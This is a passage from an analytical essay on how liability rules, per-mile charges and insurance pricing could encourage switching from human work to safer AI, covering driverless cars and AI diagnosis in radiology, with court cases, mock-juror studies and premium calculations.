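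The evidence that dense traffic imposes a cost on other drivers is fairly strong, since the effect appeared in California under every version of the model. Its size is much less certain. The margin of error on the $1,725 estimate runs from about $120 to $3,330, and the correction that tripled *c*₂ works only if the numbers of vehicles and drivers affect accident costs solely through the miles people drive. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic defend their large figures partly on the grounds that the average crash involves nearly three drivers, but Blincoe and colleagues count 22.9 million damaged vehicles in 14.2 million crashes, or about 1.6 per crash. If 70% of accident costs come from two-car crashes, a simple count suggests that the cost to others is about 70% of the average premium. The higher estimates could be right only if traffic also made driving more dangerous in other ways, perhaps by tiring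 people out.

In *Traffic congestion and accident externality*, Saito, Kato and Shimane applied the method to Japan and found that an additional driver in Kyoto, where traffic was about as dense as in California, cost others between $248 and $802. The two countries' costs per mile were much closer, which is another reason to charge by the mile. However, the American estimates leave out traffic delays and all uninsured losses. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic thought that uninsured losses alone could make the true figure 3.5 times as large.

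A surcharge meant to encourage AI needs a slightly different number from these estimates, which give the cost of adding one more average car to the road. When an automated car replaces a human-driven one, a reckless driver still has just as many cars to hit, so the gain comes from the automated car having fewer crashes. Waymo's crash counts suit this purpose well because they include crashes regardless of fault.

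### A charge per mile

Road crashes in the United States caused roughly 49 cents of harm per mile driven in 2019, in 2023 prices, based on official figures. Money losses alone come to about 12 cents. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, calculated from 36,500 deaths at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Dividing $1.37 trillion of harm by that distance gives 41.5 cents a mile in 2019 prices. The U.S. Department of Transportation multiplies 2019 prices by 1.18 to convert them to 2023 prices.

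If drivers already pay for everything except the 23% of money losses that fell on taxpayers and third parties, the external cost is 2.8 cents a mile. This assumption overstates what drivers pay, because it treats injured pedestrians' losses and the cost of health insurance as if drivers paid for them. If 70% of the harm comes from crashes between two vehicles, and those crashes would not have happened without both vehicles, each driver should also pay for the harm to the other side, which adds 70% of the average harm per mile.

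| What the charge counts | Cents per mile | For 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Money losses of taxpayers and third parties | 2.8 | $280 |
| Those, plus the other vehicle's money losses | 11 | $1,100 |
| Those, plus lost life and health in the other vehicle | 37 | $3,700 |

Most of the range comes from the value placed on life and health, and the highest figure depends on the department's value of $13.2 million for each death prevented. Leaving life and health out of a safety policy would be strange, so 37 cents is closer to what the theory requires. But a legislature that wanted an easily defended charge might start with the 2.8 cents, since people who weren't in the crash visibly pay that money.

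A national average of harm per mile will be wrong almost everywhere. In the cities where Waymo operates, the benchmark human driver is in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and the U.S. Department of Transportation puts the harm from an average injury crash at $329,500. Multiplying the two gives $1.24 of harm per mile, before subtracting anything the driver already bears, compared with the national average of 49 cents. The same calculation gives 22 cents for Waymo, which has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The city figures are probably too high, because city crashes tend to happen at lower speeds and the benchmark includes minor injuries nobody reported to the police. Still, a person driving in San Francisco very likely imposes much more harm per mile than one in rural Montana.

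The charge for AI driving has to be set on the same basis. If the AI causes 82% less harm, in line with Waymo's injury crashes, and its users bear the same share as drivers do, the charge would be about 7 cents a mile, compared with 37 cents for a human driver. The difference that should influence a buyer is therefore 30 cents. If a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, the charge rises to about 13 cents per passenger mile and the difference shrinks to 24 cents. A law that charged drivers 37 cents and driverless taxis nothing would then overstate the benefit of switching by about half.

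### Paying the state

A charge per mile is based on averages. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2019) asked whether courts could create the same incentives one crash at a time. In his model, every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. People choose how safe a car to buy and how far to travel in it, and carmakers compete to sell to them.

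Suppose A's car and B's car collide and each person loses $25,000, so the crash costs $50,000 in total. With no liability, each person bears their own $25,000 loss. Under strict liability, A pays B $25,000 and B pays A $25,000. These payments cancel out, so in this model each person loses $25,000 under either rule.

Shavell proposes that each person pay the government for the other's loss. A bears their own $25,000 loss, receives nothing from B, and pays the government $25,000 for B's loss, for a total of $50,000. B also bears $50,000, so each faces the full cost of the crash, as Vickrey recommended.

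The difference affects which car A buys. In Shavell's example, which uses deliberately high crash rates, a $31,000 car has 0.025 fewer crashes a year than a $30,000 car, avoiding $1,250 of harm for an extra $1,000. But when A bears half the cost of each crash, the safer car saves A only $625, so A buys the cheaper one. Paying the state raises A's saving to $1,250, which makes the safer car worth buying. The difference also affects how far A travels. Driving another 1,000 miles a year causes $750 of expected harm, of which A would otherwise bear only $375.

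Together A and B bear $100,000 for a crash that cost $50,000. Shavell explains that this would make them too cautious if they planned their travel jointly, but strangers decide separately, so each needs to face the whole loss. Large fleets may be an exception for the same reason. If two taxis owned by one company collide, the company already bears the damage to both, and charging it the full loss for each taxi would make it pay double.

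Making carmakers strictly liable doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose A's carmaker pays for B's loss and B's carmaker pays for A's. Each carmaker recovers its expected payments from its own customers, which Shavell assumes it does through a fee per mile. A pays a fee based on B's $25,000 loss but no longer worries about A's own loss, because B's carmaker will cover it, so A again faces only half the cost. Kyle Logue's plan to make carmakers pay for every crash involving their cars would presumably have the same problem whenever two cars collide, since the carmakers would split the cost.

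In the model, a carmaker facing no liability builds cars as safe as one facing strict liability, because buyers know how safe each car is and will pay more for one that is less likely to cost them $25,000. Real buyers can't easily judge a car's software, and someone hailing a taxi will hardly try. When buyers can't judge safety, liability gives the maker a reason to take care that the market does not, so the finding that strict liability achieves nothing is probably too strong. The point that each side faces only part of the cost still holds.

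The problem doesn't arise when only one side gets hurt. If a car breaks a cyclist's leg and its maker compensates the cyclist in full, the maker bears nearly the whole cost of the crash. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well in such cases, provided that careless victims can lose their claims. Diagnosis is similar, because a missed tumour harms the patient's health and not the radiologist's. But many patients receive nothing, and paying them would improve the clinic's incentives without the need to send the money to the state.

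### Roads shared with human drivers

Shavell built the model for a future in which people no longer drive, but argues that the same reasoning applies while they still do. Drivers, motorcyclists and even pedestrians would behave better if each bore the full cost of every accident they were in. If damages for automated cars' accidents went to the state while drivers stayed under the negligence standard, drivers would take proper care but would still drive too much.

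That halfway arrangement could also slow the adoption of AI. A careful driver who collides with an automated car would bear only the driver's own $25,000, while the owner of the automated car would bear $50,000. If the automated car had 60% as many crashes as a human driver, its owner would bear $30,000 for every $25,000 the driver bore, so the safer car would cost more to run. The rule would favour the automated car only if it had fewer than half as many crashes. To encourage safer cars, liability to the state would have to apply to human drivers as well.

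Shavell's payment to the state would be difficult to apply to human drivers, because two drivers who crashed could avoid owing $50,000 between them by not reporting it. Automated cars record their own movements, so Shavell expects the state to learn about their crashes. Human drivers already leave about 60% of damage-only crashes unreported, according to Blincoe and colleagues. A charge on miles, fuel or insurance premiums avoids this problem, because drivers owe it whether or not they crash. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic preferred a tax on premiums because insurers already charge dangerous drivers more, and they put the right rate for California at roughly 200% to 400%. They doubted that American voters would accept such a tax, and charges that high would be hardest on drivers with little money.

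Gerhard Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls the idea of paying the state so "outlandish" that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it, and finds it easier to imagine them replacing liability entirely with public fines. Finsinger and Pauly proposed an earlier version, a "double liability rule", in 1990. Wagner questions whether the idea holds up even in theory, since it would mean that liability law had been developing in the wrong direction for over two thousand years. Perhaps that is true for collisions between cars, but for most of that time the law dealt mainly with people who injured others without getting hurt themselves. In those cases, compensating the victim gives the injurer much the same incentive as paying the state.

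The more serious objection is that victims would get nothing from whoever hit them. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves against injury and damage, and that this costs less than suing. The savings could be large, since Vickrey reported that less than 45% of drivers' liability premiums reached injured people, with the rest going to commissions, court costs, lawyers and profits. But a cyclist without insurance would get no compensation for a broken leg, and few policies pay for pain. The state could use the revenue to compensate people outside cars without weakening anyone's incentives much, since the risk of injury is already a good reason to be careful. Compensating car owners too would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve.

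### Charging more than the harm

The argument for making drivers pay applies equally to AI. In the earlier example, the driver's bill has risen to $1,000. If a cap on damages cuts what the buyer of an automated car pays for harm from $400 to $100, the driver saves $900 by switching, although the switch prevents only $600 of harm. If the automated car costs $800 a year more, the driver will buy it, and society will spend $800 to avoid $600 of harm.

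Lawmakers unwilling to charge drivers might try to correct the choice by making the AI cheaper instead. In this case, they would have to waive the AI's entire $400 charge and pay each buyer another $200. People would then choose correctly between the two cars, but using either would cost too little, and the maker would gain nothing by preventing crashes.

A charge on human driving above its external cost is in effect a subsidy to AI, funded by drivers. It can do harm even where no AI is available. Suppose someone's driving is worth $1,200 a year to them and causes $1,000 of harm, and no automated car serves their town. They would keep driving if charged $1,000, with a net benefit of $200. A $1,500 charge would make them stop, losing that $200 without spreading safer technology.

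Such a subsidy could still be justified if early use of AI makes later use safer. If each automated mile driven today prevents five cents of future harm, and the company gains nothing from that, a five-cent subsidy per mile makes sense. But a company whose software improves will usually win more customers, so it already has a reason to sell its early rides cheaply. Only the lessons that reach others, such as rival makers or regulators, justify public money. The subsidy should also fall over time. After 271 million miles, Waymo probably learns very little from one more sunny mile in Phoenix, though it could learn a good deal from its first winter in Denver.

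## Should a person be liable for harm that AI would have prevented?

A legislature would have to approve a charge on human driving, but courts could make driving more expensive on their own by treating people as negligent when they cause harm that AI would have prevented. Judges have often found people negligent for not using a new safety device. Unlike driverless cars, though, most of those devices, such as radios and X-ray machines, helped people do a job rather than doing it for them.

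### Tugs without radios

In 1928 the tugboat T.J. Hooper sailed off the Atlantic coast without a working radio, and its crew missed storm warnings. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) recounts the resulting court case. The trial court found that a radio would probably have prevented the loss. Coastal tugs did not generally carry radios, however, and courts sometimes accepted following industry custom as a full defence. In 1932 the appeal judge, Learned Hand, rejected that defence. A suitable radio was cheap, and Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

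Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in the Carroll Towing case of 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *PL* becomes the reduction in expected loss, and the formula matches the earlier condition for a worthwhile switch, *p* < *H* − *A*. The clinic and the driver who turned down worthwhile AI in the earlier examples would both fail the test. In practice, courts rarely have the figures that the formula needs. They also normally ask how carefully someone drove, and not whether that person should have been driving at all.

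For most of the twentieth century, American doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had done what other doctors did. Washington State's highest court made a famous exception in Helling v. Carey in 1974. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court held that the test was so cheap that they should have given it anyway. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly, but by 2009 almost half the states had come to judge doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did.

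Courts have also become quicker to hear claims about new equipment. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat a failure to take an X-ray as plainly negligent, because witnesses had described taking X-rays as extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish negligence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's figures for how long each new kind of imaging was in use before someone sued over it: more than 10 years for ultrasound, 8 for CT and 4 for MRI.

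### A lighter rule for safer makers

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes that a maker that proves its AI system safer than people should face negligence claims instead of strict product liability. Later, once AI was practical to use, courts would judge people by what the AI would have done.

The argument for the lighter rule is that liability otherwise gives a business a reason to hire a driver instead of buying software that costs the same, because an injured person must prove that a driver was careless but only that software was defective. Abbott accepts that a lighter rule would weaken makers' incentive to improve their software, but thinks wider use matters more. Suppose human driving kills one person per 100 million miles and automated driving kills one per billion. If each covers ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making automated driving ten times safer would cut the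 total to 101, while automating the human-driven miles with the original software would cut it to 20.

The example has only two cars, so it leaves out a company's ability to send better software to its whole fleet. If AI already drove half of all miles, making it ten times safer would save as many lives as moving another 5% of all miles from people to AI. The argument is therefore much stronger when few cars drive themselves. It easily holds today, when Waymo covers less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive.

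The lighter rule might help makers less than Abbott suggests, because claims over a car's design already resemble negligence claims. Abbott would have courts look at what the car did and ignore how its maker designed it. If a driverless car pulled out in front of a cyclist whom any careful driver would have seen, the cyclist could win without hiring an expert to examine the software. Claims would become harder mostly when a careful person would have crashed too.

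To qualify, a maker would have to show that its system was probably safer than people on average. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that have fewer collisions overall but hit more white cars. Someone in a white car would still have to prove negligence, because switching to self-driving cars prevents more crashes than it causes. This may seem harsh on groups the AI serves badly, but the 100 patients in the earlier example would keep most of their claims. Abbott expects the maker to be liable for a tumour that a doctor should have found. The software missed 40 of these patients' tumours and doctors would have missed only 10, so doctors would have found at least 30 of the 40.

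A maker could also lose the lighter rule. If Tesla predicted that its cars would cause one death per 200 million miles, and they actually caused one per 50 million, Abbott would return the company to strict liability. That actual rate is worse than American drivers' rate. Over 200 million miles, the company would expect one death at the predicted rate and four at the actual rate. If the prediction were accurate, four or more deaths would occur only about 2% of the time, so the error would probably be detectable. Waymo drives 200 million miles in about a year, but a small company might need a decade.

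The lighter rule would have the earlier benefit of giving Waymo's rivals a reason to publish their mileage, since a company that keeps its mileage secret could not prove that its cars are safer than human drivers.

### A child 150 feet ahead

Judging people against AI would be a larger change. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour on dry pavement. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 88 feet before braking and may need another 80 feet to stop, so the car hits the child. An ordinary negligence claim would probably fail, because a careful driver could not have stopped in time. In Abbott's example, the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software drives it. If the driver were judged against AI, the child's family could show that figure to a jury, and the driver would be liable despite having done everything a person could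 do.

No one can match good enough software, but Abbott replies that negligence law has never excused people merely because they couldn't do better. In the 1837 English case Vaughan v. Menlove, the court refused to lower the standard for a defendant of below-normal intelligence. An American court later held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the slips of someone "born hasty and awkward" trouble the neighbours as much as carelessness does.

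The comparison is only partly convincing. The court held the 77-year-old to a standard that most drivers could meet, but no driver can react as fast as the software. Losing the case would make driving more expensive without showing the driver how to drive better. Abbott acknowledges this, and would let people who value driving continue at their own risk. The rule would therefore work more like the charge for harm described earlier than like a finding of wrongdoing.

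Abbott rejects holding drivers liable on the grounds that a reasonable person would have taken the driverless car. In one example, a careful driver skids on black ice. The software is ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe as they are on ice. If the driver's mistake was choosing to drive, the driver would be liable even though the software would probably have crashed too. Comparing how the driver and the software would each have handled the ice avoids that result.

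If courts could decide every case correctly, Abbott's two rules would also produce the right price difference between human work and AI. In the earlier example, human work killed 100 people a year and AI would kill 40, of whom 30 would have died either way. People would pay for the 70 deaths that AI would have prevented, and makers would pay for the 10 that a careful person would have prevented. The difference of 60 deaths equals the number of lives saved, on net, by switching to AI. But Abbott would eventually judge AI against other AI. If every company's software then made the same 10 fatal mistakes, makers would pay the victims' families nothing, and the difference would grow to 70, which overstates the benefit of AI.

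Much of the cost of stricter liability might not reach drivers, because a court cannot make an insurer pay more than the policy's limit. A higher standard of care would therefore need higher compulsory insurance. Victims would also need evidence of what the software would have done. Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona show that such evidence can be produced. But Waymo benefits whenever a court decides that its software would have done better, so courts would need someone independent to run the reconstructions.

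Abbott concedes that the rule would be too harsh when automation is new. The injured person would have to show that the defendant could practicably have used AI. Courts would keep the ordinary standard in four situations:

- no suitable system existed
- the defendant could not get one
- it cost too much
- something more important required a person, such as a regulation

A perfectly safe car that cost $1 million would not count as a practical alternative. Someone in central Phoenix who could have called a Waymo might be liable for hitting the child, while the same driver in a town without driverless taxis would not be. For now, these exceptions would probably cover most driving in the United States.

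### Making makers pay more

Trial lawyers, many of whom earn their living by suing companies for injured people, generally want makers of driverless cars to bear more liability. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) sets out their case. The association opposed immunity for makers and expected courts to handle driverless cars as they had handled automatic elevators. In the long run it favoured strict liability, so that victims and governments would not pay for crashes they could not control. It also credited lawsuits with helping to make electronic stability control standard, after carmakers had sold it as an option or kept it for luxury models.

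Its history of automation also shows a risk in judging people against machines. Pilots tended to take the blame for crashes even when the autopilot had put them in an impossible situation. When an automated Nissan run by Cruise crashed in San Francisco, the company blamed the human driver, who had taken control a few seconds earlier to correct the car's error. If courts compared that driver with ideal software, the driver would almost always lose. Abbott would let courts hold both the driver and the maker liable when both were at fault, but a jury would still have to decide how much anyone could have done in those few seconds.

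In *An alternative to specific regulations for robocars* (Robohub, 2016), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton proposed temporarily doubling what makers pay for crashes their systems cause. He wanted to reassure people who fear machines, while avoiding detailed regulation before anyone knew the best way to make the technology safe. The extra liability would shrink and then disappear after perhaps a decade.

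Templeton put the insurance cost of human crashes at about six cents a mile. With crash costs doubled, an automated car would have to be twice as safe to match that. A car with 82% fewer crashes, in line with Waymo's record for injuries, would cost about two cents a mile to insure. But a car with 30% fewer crashes would cost more than eight cents, and people might keep driving themselves because it would cost less. Doubling would therefore hold back cars that are only modestly safer than people. Templeton also recognized that doubling would make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

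The EU's new Product Liability Directive holds makers strictly liable for defective products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut this presumption. A maker whose product has a good average safety record remains strictly liable, whereas Abbott's plan would judge that maker under negligence. The directive leaves the negligence of drivers and doctors to national law. The EU had considered a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but has withdrawn it.

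### When must a doctor use the software?

Froomkin and colleagues argue that malpractice law will require AI for some diagnoses once it is demonstrably better than doctors. They count it as better if it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other, such as false alarms. They expect the change to come quickly because hospitals can send scans to software running elsewhere instead of buying new machines. A hospital that refused to use the AI would risk a lawsuit whenever one of its doctors missed something, and its insurer would soon object.

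At first, the best care might come from a doctor and software together, since they make different mistakes. The Swedish mammography trial supports that combination. But the software might improve until the doctor added nothing, and then a hospital could meet the standard of care without paying for the doctor. Froomkin and colleagues worry that fewer doctors would then train in the specialty, leaving fewer people to check the software or make the diagnoses needed to train its successor. If the software kept making the same mistake and doctors kept treating patients accordingly, a better treatment might never show up in the records.

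To preserve doctors' expertise, Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as software plus meaningful review by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive and that some patients might be unable to afford care. If the doctor adds nothing to today's diagnosis, today's patient also pays for a benefit to future patients. They discuss another option, a tax on diagnostic AI to fund a small corps of expert radiologists who would check the software and produce new training data. Setting the corps's budget would be difficult, but the corps would preserve the expertise at a lower cost than having a doctor review every scan.

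Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, denies that better average performance is enough to create a duty. She writes about English law, which gives doctors more protection than Hand gave tug owners. In Bolam, a 1957 case, a doctor gave electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the patient was severely injured. Medical practice varied at the time, and the doctor was not negligent because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the method. In Bolitho, a 1997 case about a doctor's failure to intubate a child who then died, the doctor also won, but the court added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. An English radiologist can therefore read scans without AI as long as responsible colleagues do the same and have good reasons. If those reasons stopped making sense, a court could reject the practice even if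 it were common.

Berz points out that software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor on trial, and that good average results can hide worse results for minority groups. She thinks a duty to use AI should arise only after regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for England's health service, has endorsed it, and doctors understand it well enough to use it sensibly.

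The first condition, pre-deployment transparency, is that doctors know a program's purpose, the source of its data and its known weaknesses before adopting it. The second, post-deployment interpretability, applies to each result. A display that reads "malignancy risk: 0.72" gives a doctor little information. It could also show which features of the tumour raised the score, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. Once a program met all these requirements, a doctor who did not use it would have to explain why. Acceptable reasons would include the patient's refusal or a condition outside the program's scope, but not a vague unease about AI.

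The condition about information before adoption is easier to defend than the one about explaining each result. Doctors prescribe drugs because trials show that they work, often without knowing exactly how, and a good trial of diagnostic software provides the same kind of reason to trust it. Requiring an explanation for every result could make a less accurate program compulsory because its results come with neat explanations, while leaving a more accurate one optional. Human explanations can be unreliable too. Froomkin and colleagues note that people easily construct stories about their decisions, and that nobody should assume these stories are accurate.

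With scans, it is easier than with most medical decisions to tell whether AI could have helped a particular patient, not just patients on average. After a doctor misses a tumour, an expert can run the stored scan through the software that was available at the time and see whether it marks the right place. A correct mark would not prove that the doctor was negligent. The court would also need to know the software's false alarm rate, because a program that marked every scan would catch every tumour.

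### What mock jurors thought

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge a doctor who rejects an AI system's advice. They ran the study in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of American adults. They excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

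Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American jurors choose between experts hired by each side.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
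|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the other dose, a difference of 1.22 points for the same treatment. The AI's support also raised the score of a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose by 1.22 points. Choosing the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points, so these participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard.

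Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans in 2023 and describe it as a replication, but the effect was only about a third as large. Following the AI raised ratings by 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.29. The German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI recommended it. They rated the standard dose only 0.24 points lower when the AI advised against it, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. They seem to have accepted AI advice as a reason for unusual treatment without clearly blaming a doctor who kept to the standard dose.

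These results are good evidence that liability need not discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, but weaker evidence that jurors would punish a doctor for ignoring it. In the stories where the doctor rejected the advice and the patient was harmed, the AI appears to have been right, and participants may have been reacting to that. They also heard no expert witnesses and didn't have to agree on a verdict. Tobia and colleagues say that their experiment cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who had no AI advice, as in a clinic that refuses to buy the software.

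Real jurors might be harder on a radiologist who dismisses the software's warning about a tumour than on a doctor who chooses a dose. Berlin observed that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. According to *Radiologist burnout* (2026), some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. At those institutions, the patient's lawyer could show the jury a scan on which the software had marked the tumour before the radiologist dismissed the warning.

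### Better care or defensive deference?

A doctor who fears such a lawsuit might follow the software even when it is probably wrong. Suppose the doctor disagrees with the software and thinks it has a probability *q* of being wrong. If wrongly overruling it and wrongly following it would harm the patient equally, the doctor should overrule it when *q* is above one half. But suppose harmed patients win 60% of their lawsuits when the doctor overruled the software and 30% when the doctor followed it. The doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit is then 0.6(1 − *q*) after overruling and 0.3*q* after following, so overruling is legally safer only when *q* is above two thirds. A doctor who is 60% sure that the software is wrong can therefore reduce the risk of liability by following it, even though this makes harm to the patient more likely.

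Whether pressure to follow the software harms patients depends on how good the doctor's judgment is. If doctors who feel 60% sure are right only 40% of the time, the pressure improves care. The mock-juror experiments can't show whether it helps or harms patients, because they measured how people judge a doctor after harm has occurred, not how often each choice causes harm.

In cancer screening, the pressure would probably lead to too many follow-up tests. Berz gives the example of a test that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, it would flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 without the disease. Missed diagnoses are the errors most likely to get a radiologist sued, so a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to call back nearly all 98 women. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited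 in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

Past technologies show that legal pressure can promote both useful tools and disappointing ones. X-rays deserved to become standard, but electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, is a more worrying case. Froomkin and colleagues report that early studies led doctors to expect it to halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but patients kept winning malpractice cases, and American hospitals still used it in about 85% of births. The same could happen with AI diagnosis if courts made a program compulsory based on early results and it later performed worse than expected.

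Some evidence suggests that doctors respond to the legal standard. According to research that Froomkin and colleagues cite, when states stopped judging doctors by custom and adopted a national standard of reasonable care, their doctors' use of new treatments moved towards the national average. Such a change is an improvement only where the national average is better than what doctors were doing before.

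Liability seems better suited to a hospital's decision whether to buy software than to a doctor's decision to overrule it. The software's average accuracy is the right evidence for the purchase because the purchase affects every scan the hospital reads. But a radiologist looking at one scan may know something the average leaves out, such as that the spot the software marked is a scar visible on a scan from ten years ago.

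Berz proposes that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the software's result, so that a court could judge their reasons as well as the fact that they disagreed with it. English courts can already hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. In one case, the court treated an injured worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements. If a radiologist dismisses a spot the software flagged and it later proves to be cancer, they have a much stronger defence if they wrote "old scar, unchanged since 2016" than if they wrote nothing.

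## How do insurers price human and automated work?

Drivers and clinics pay for lawsuits mostly through insurance premiums. If AI causes fewer accidents than people, its work should cost less to insure, and the savings could encourage people to switch to AI without any new law. Insurers have begun to offer lower prices for automated driving, but a large fall in accidents can produce a much smaller fall in premiums.

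### What goes into a premium

An insurer estimates how many claims a policyholder will generate and how much each will cost. It then adds its expenses, such as staff and commissions, and a margin in case the estimate is too low. The yearly premium is roughly

*premium* = *f* × *s* + *e* + *m*

where *f* is the expected number of claims a year, *s* is the average cost of a claim, *e* is expenses and *m* is the margin for uncertainty. In this invented example, the automated car has 80% fewer claims than the human-driven one.

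| | Human-driven car | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 cars a year | 6 | 1.2 |
| Average claim | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected claims per car | $600 | $240 |
| Expenses | $200 | $150 |
| Margin for uncertainty | $40 | $110 |
| Premium | $840 | $500 |

The premium falls by only 40% because each claim costs twice as much, the insurer still has to cover its overhead, and it wants a bigger margin because it knows less about the automated car.

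Claims can become more expensive even if crashes become milder, because sensors cost a lot to replace. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* reports that electric cars already cost more to insure, at an average of $3,159 a year in 2026 compared with $2,218 for petrol cars, largely because repairs and batteries cost more. *The future of safe and sustainable mobility*, by the German insurer Allianz, predicts that automated cars will bring fewer but more expensive claims, along with new risks from software failures and cyberattacks.

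The margin is large when an insurer has few past claims to learn from. In announcing its research with Swiss Re, Waymo (2022) said that traditional methods, which rely on past data, would not work for driverless cars because there had been too few collisions. The claims study that followed reduced the uncertainty about Waymo's cars, but insurers still know little about a new company's cars.

### Half price, with a driver watching

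The American insurer Lemonade gives Tesla owners 50% off its normal rate for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software and charges the full rate for miles they drive themselves. With the owner's permission, it gets the mileage directly from the car. The offer launched in Arizona in January 2026, and by November Lemonade (2026) listed it as available in six states.

A person still has to supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, despite its name. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) calls it a driver-assistance system. Lemonade's discount is therefore no evidence of what the software would cost to insure by itself.

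The discount also cuts the total bill by less than half. In some states, including Arizona and Oregon, Lemonade's customers pay a base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If the base rate were $60 a month and the mileage rate six cents, someone who drove 1,000 miles a month would pay $120. If the software drove half of those miles at half the mileage rate, the bill would fall to $105, a saving of 12.5%. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla's own insurance arm offers a discount of up to 10%, which is much closer to 12.5% than to 50%.

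Lemonade's explanation of its 50% discount relies on crash figures from Tesla. They show 52% fewer crashes with the driving software overall, but only 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. An owner who uses the software only on highways gets the same discount for a much smaller reduction in crashes. *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Lemonade's managers have said the 50% comes from their own analysis, but Lemonade's explanation includes no claims data.

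Owners also choose when to use the software, which could mislead an insurer. Suppose someone drives 5,000 easy miles a year, which cost the insurer four cents each in claims, and 5,000 hard miles, which cost eight cents each, for an average total of $600. If the owner uses the software only on the easy miles and it makes no difference to safety, those miles will still look half as dangerous as the rest. If the insurer had been charging six cents for every mile and now halves the price of software-driven miles, it will collect $450 to cover $600 of claims. It would have to raise the price of human-driven miles to make up the difference, even though the owner's driving is no more dangerous than before.

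Lemonade may have other reasons to be generous. Phillips reports that it converts about 70% more potential customers with this product than with comparable ordinary cover, and that handling claims costs it 5% of premiums, compared with about 9% for the industry. Still, Lemonade (2025) said that it was spending 76% of its car premiums on claims. If that spending halved and everything else stayed the same, premiums could fall by 38%.

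### Robotaxis by the mile

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver, so their insurance is a better test of what automated driving costs. Apollo, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, first covered an automated vehicle in 2015. In March 2026, Apollo (2026) announced a program for Uber's driverless partners that covers the software developer, carmaker and fleet operator under a single policy. Apollo prices such cover by the mile, delivery or trip, according to Insurance Business' *Uber gets dedicated AV insurance as driverless ambitions scale*.

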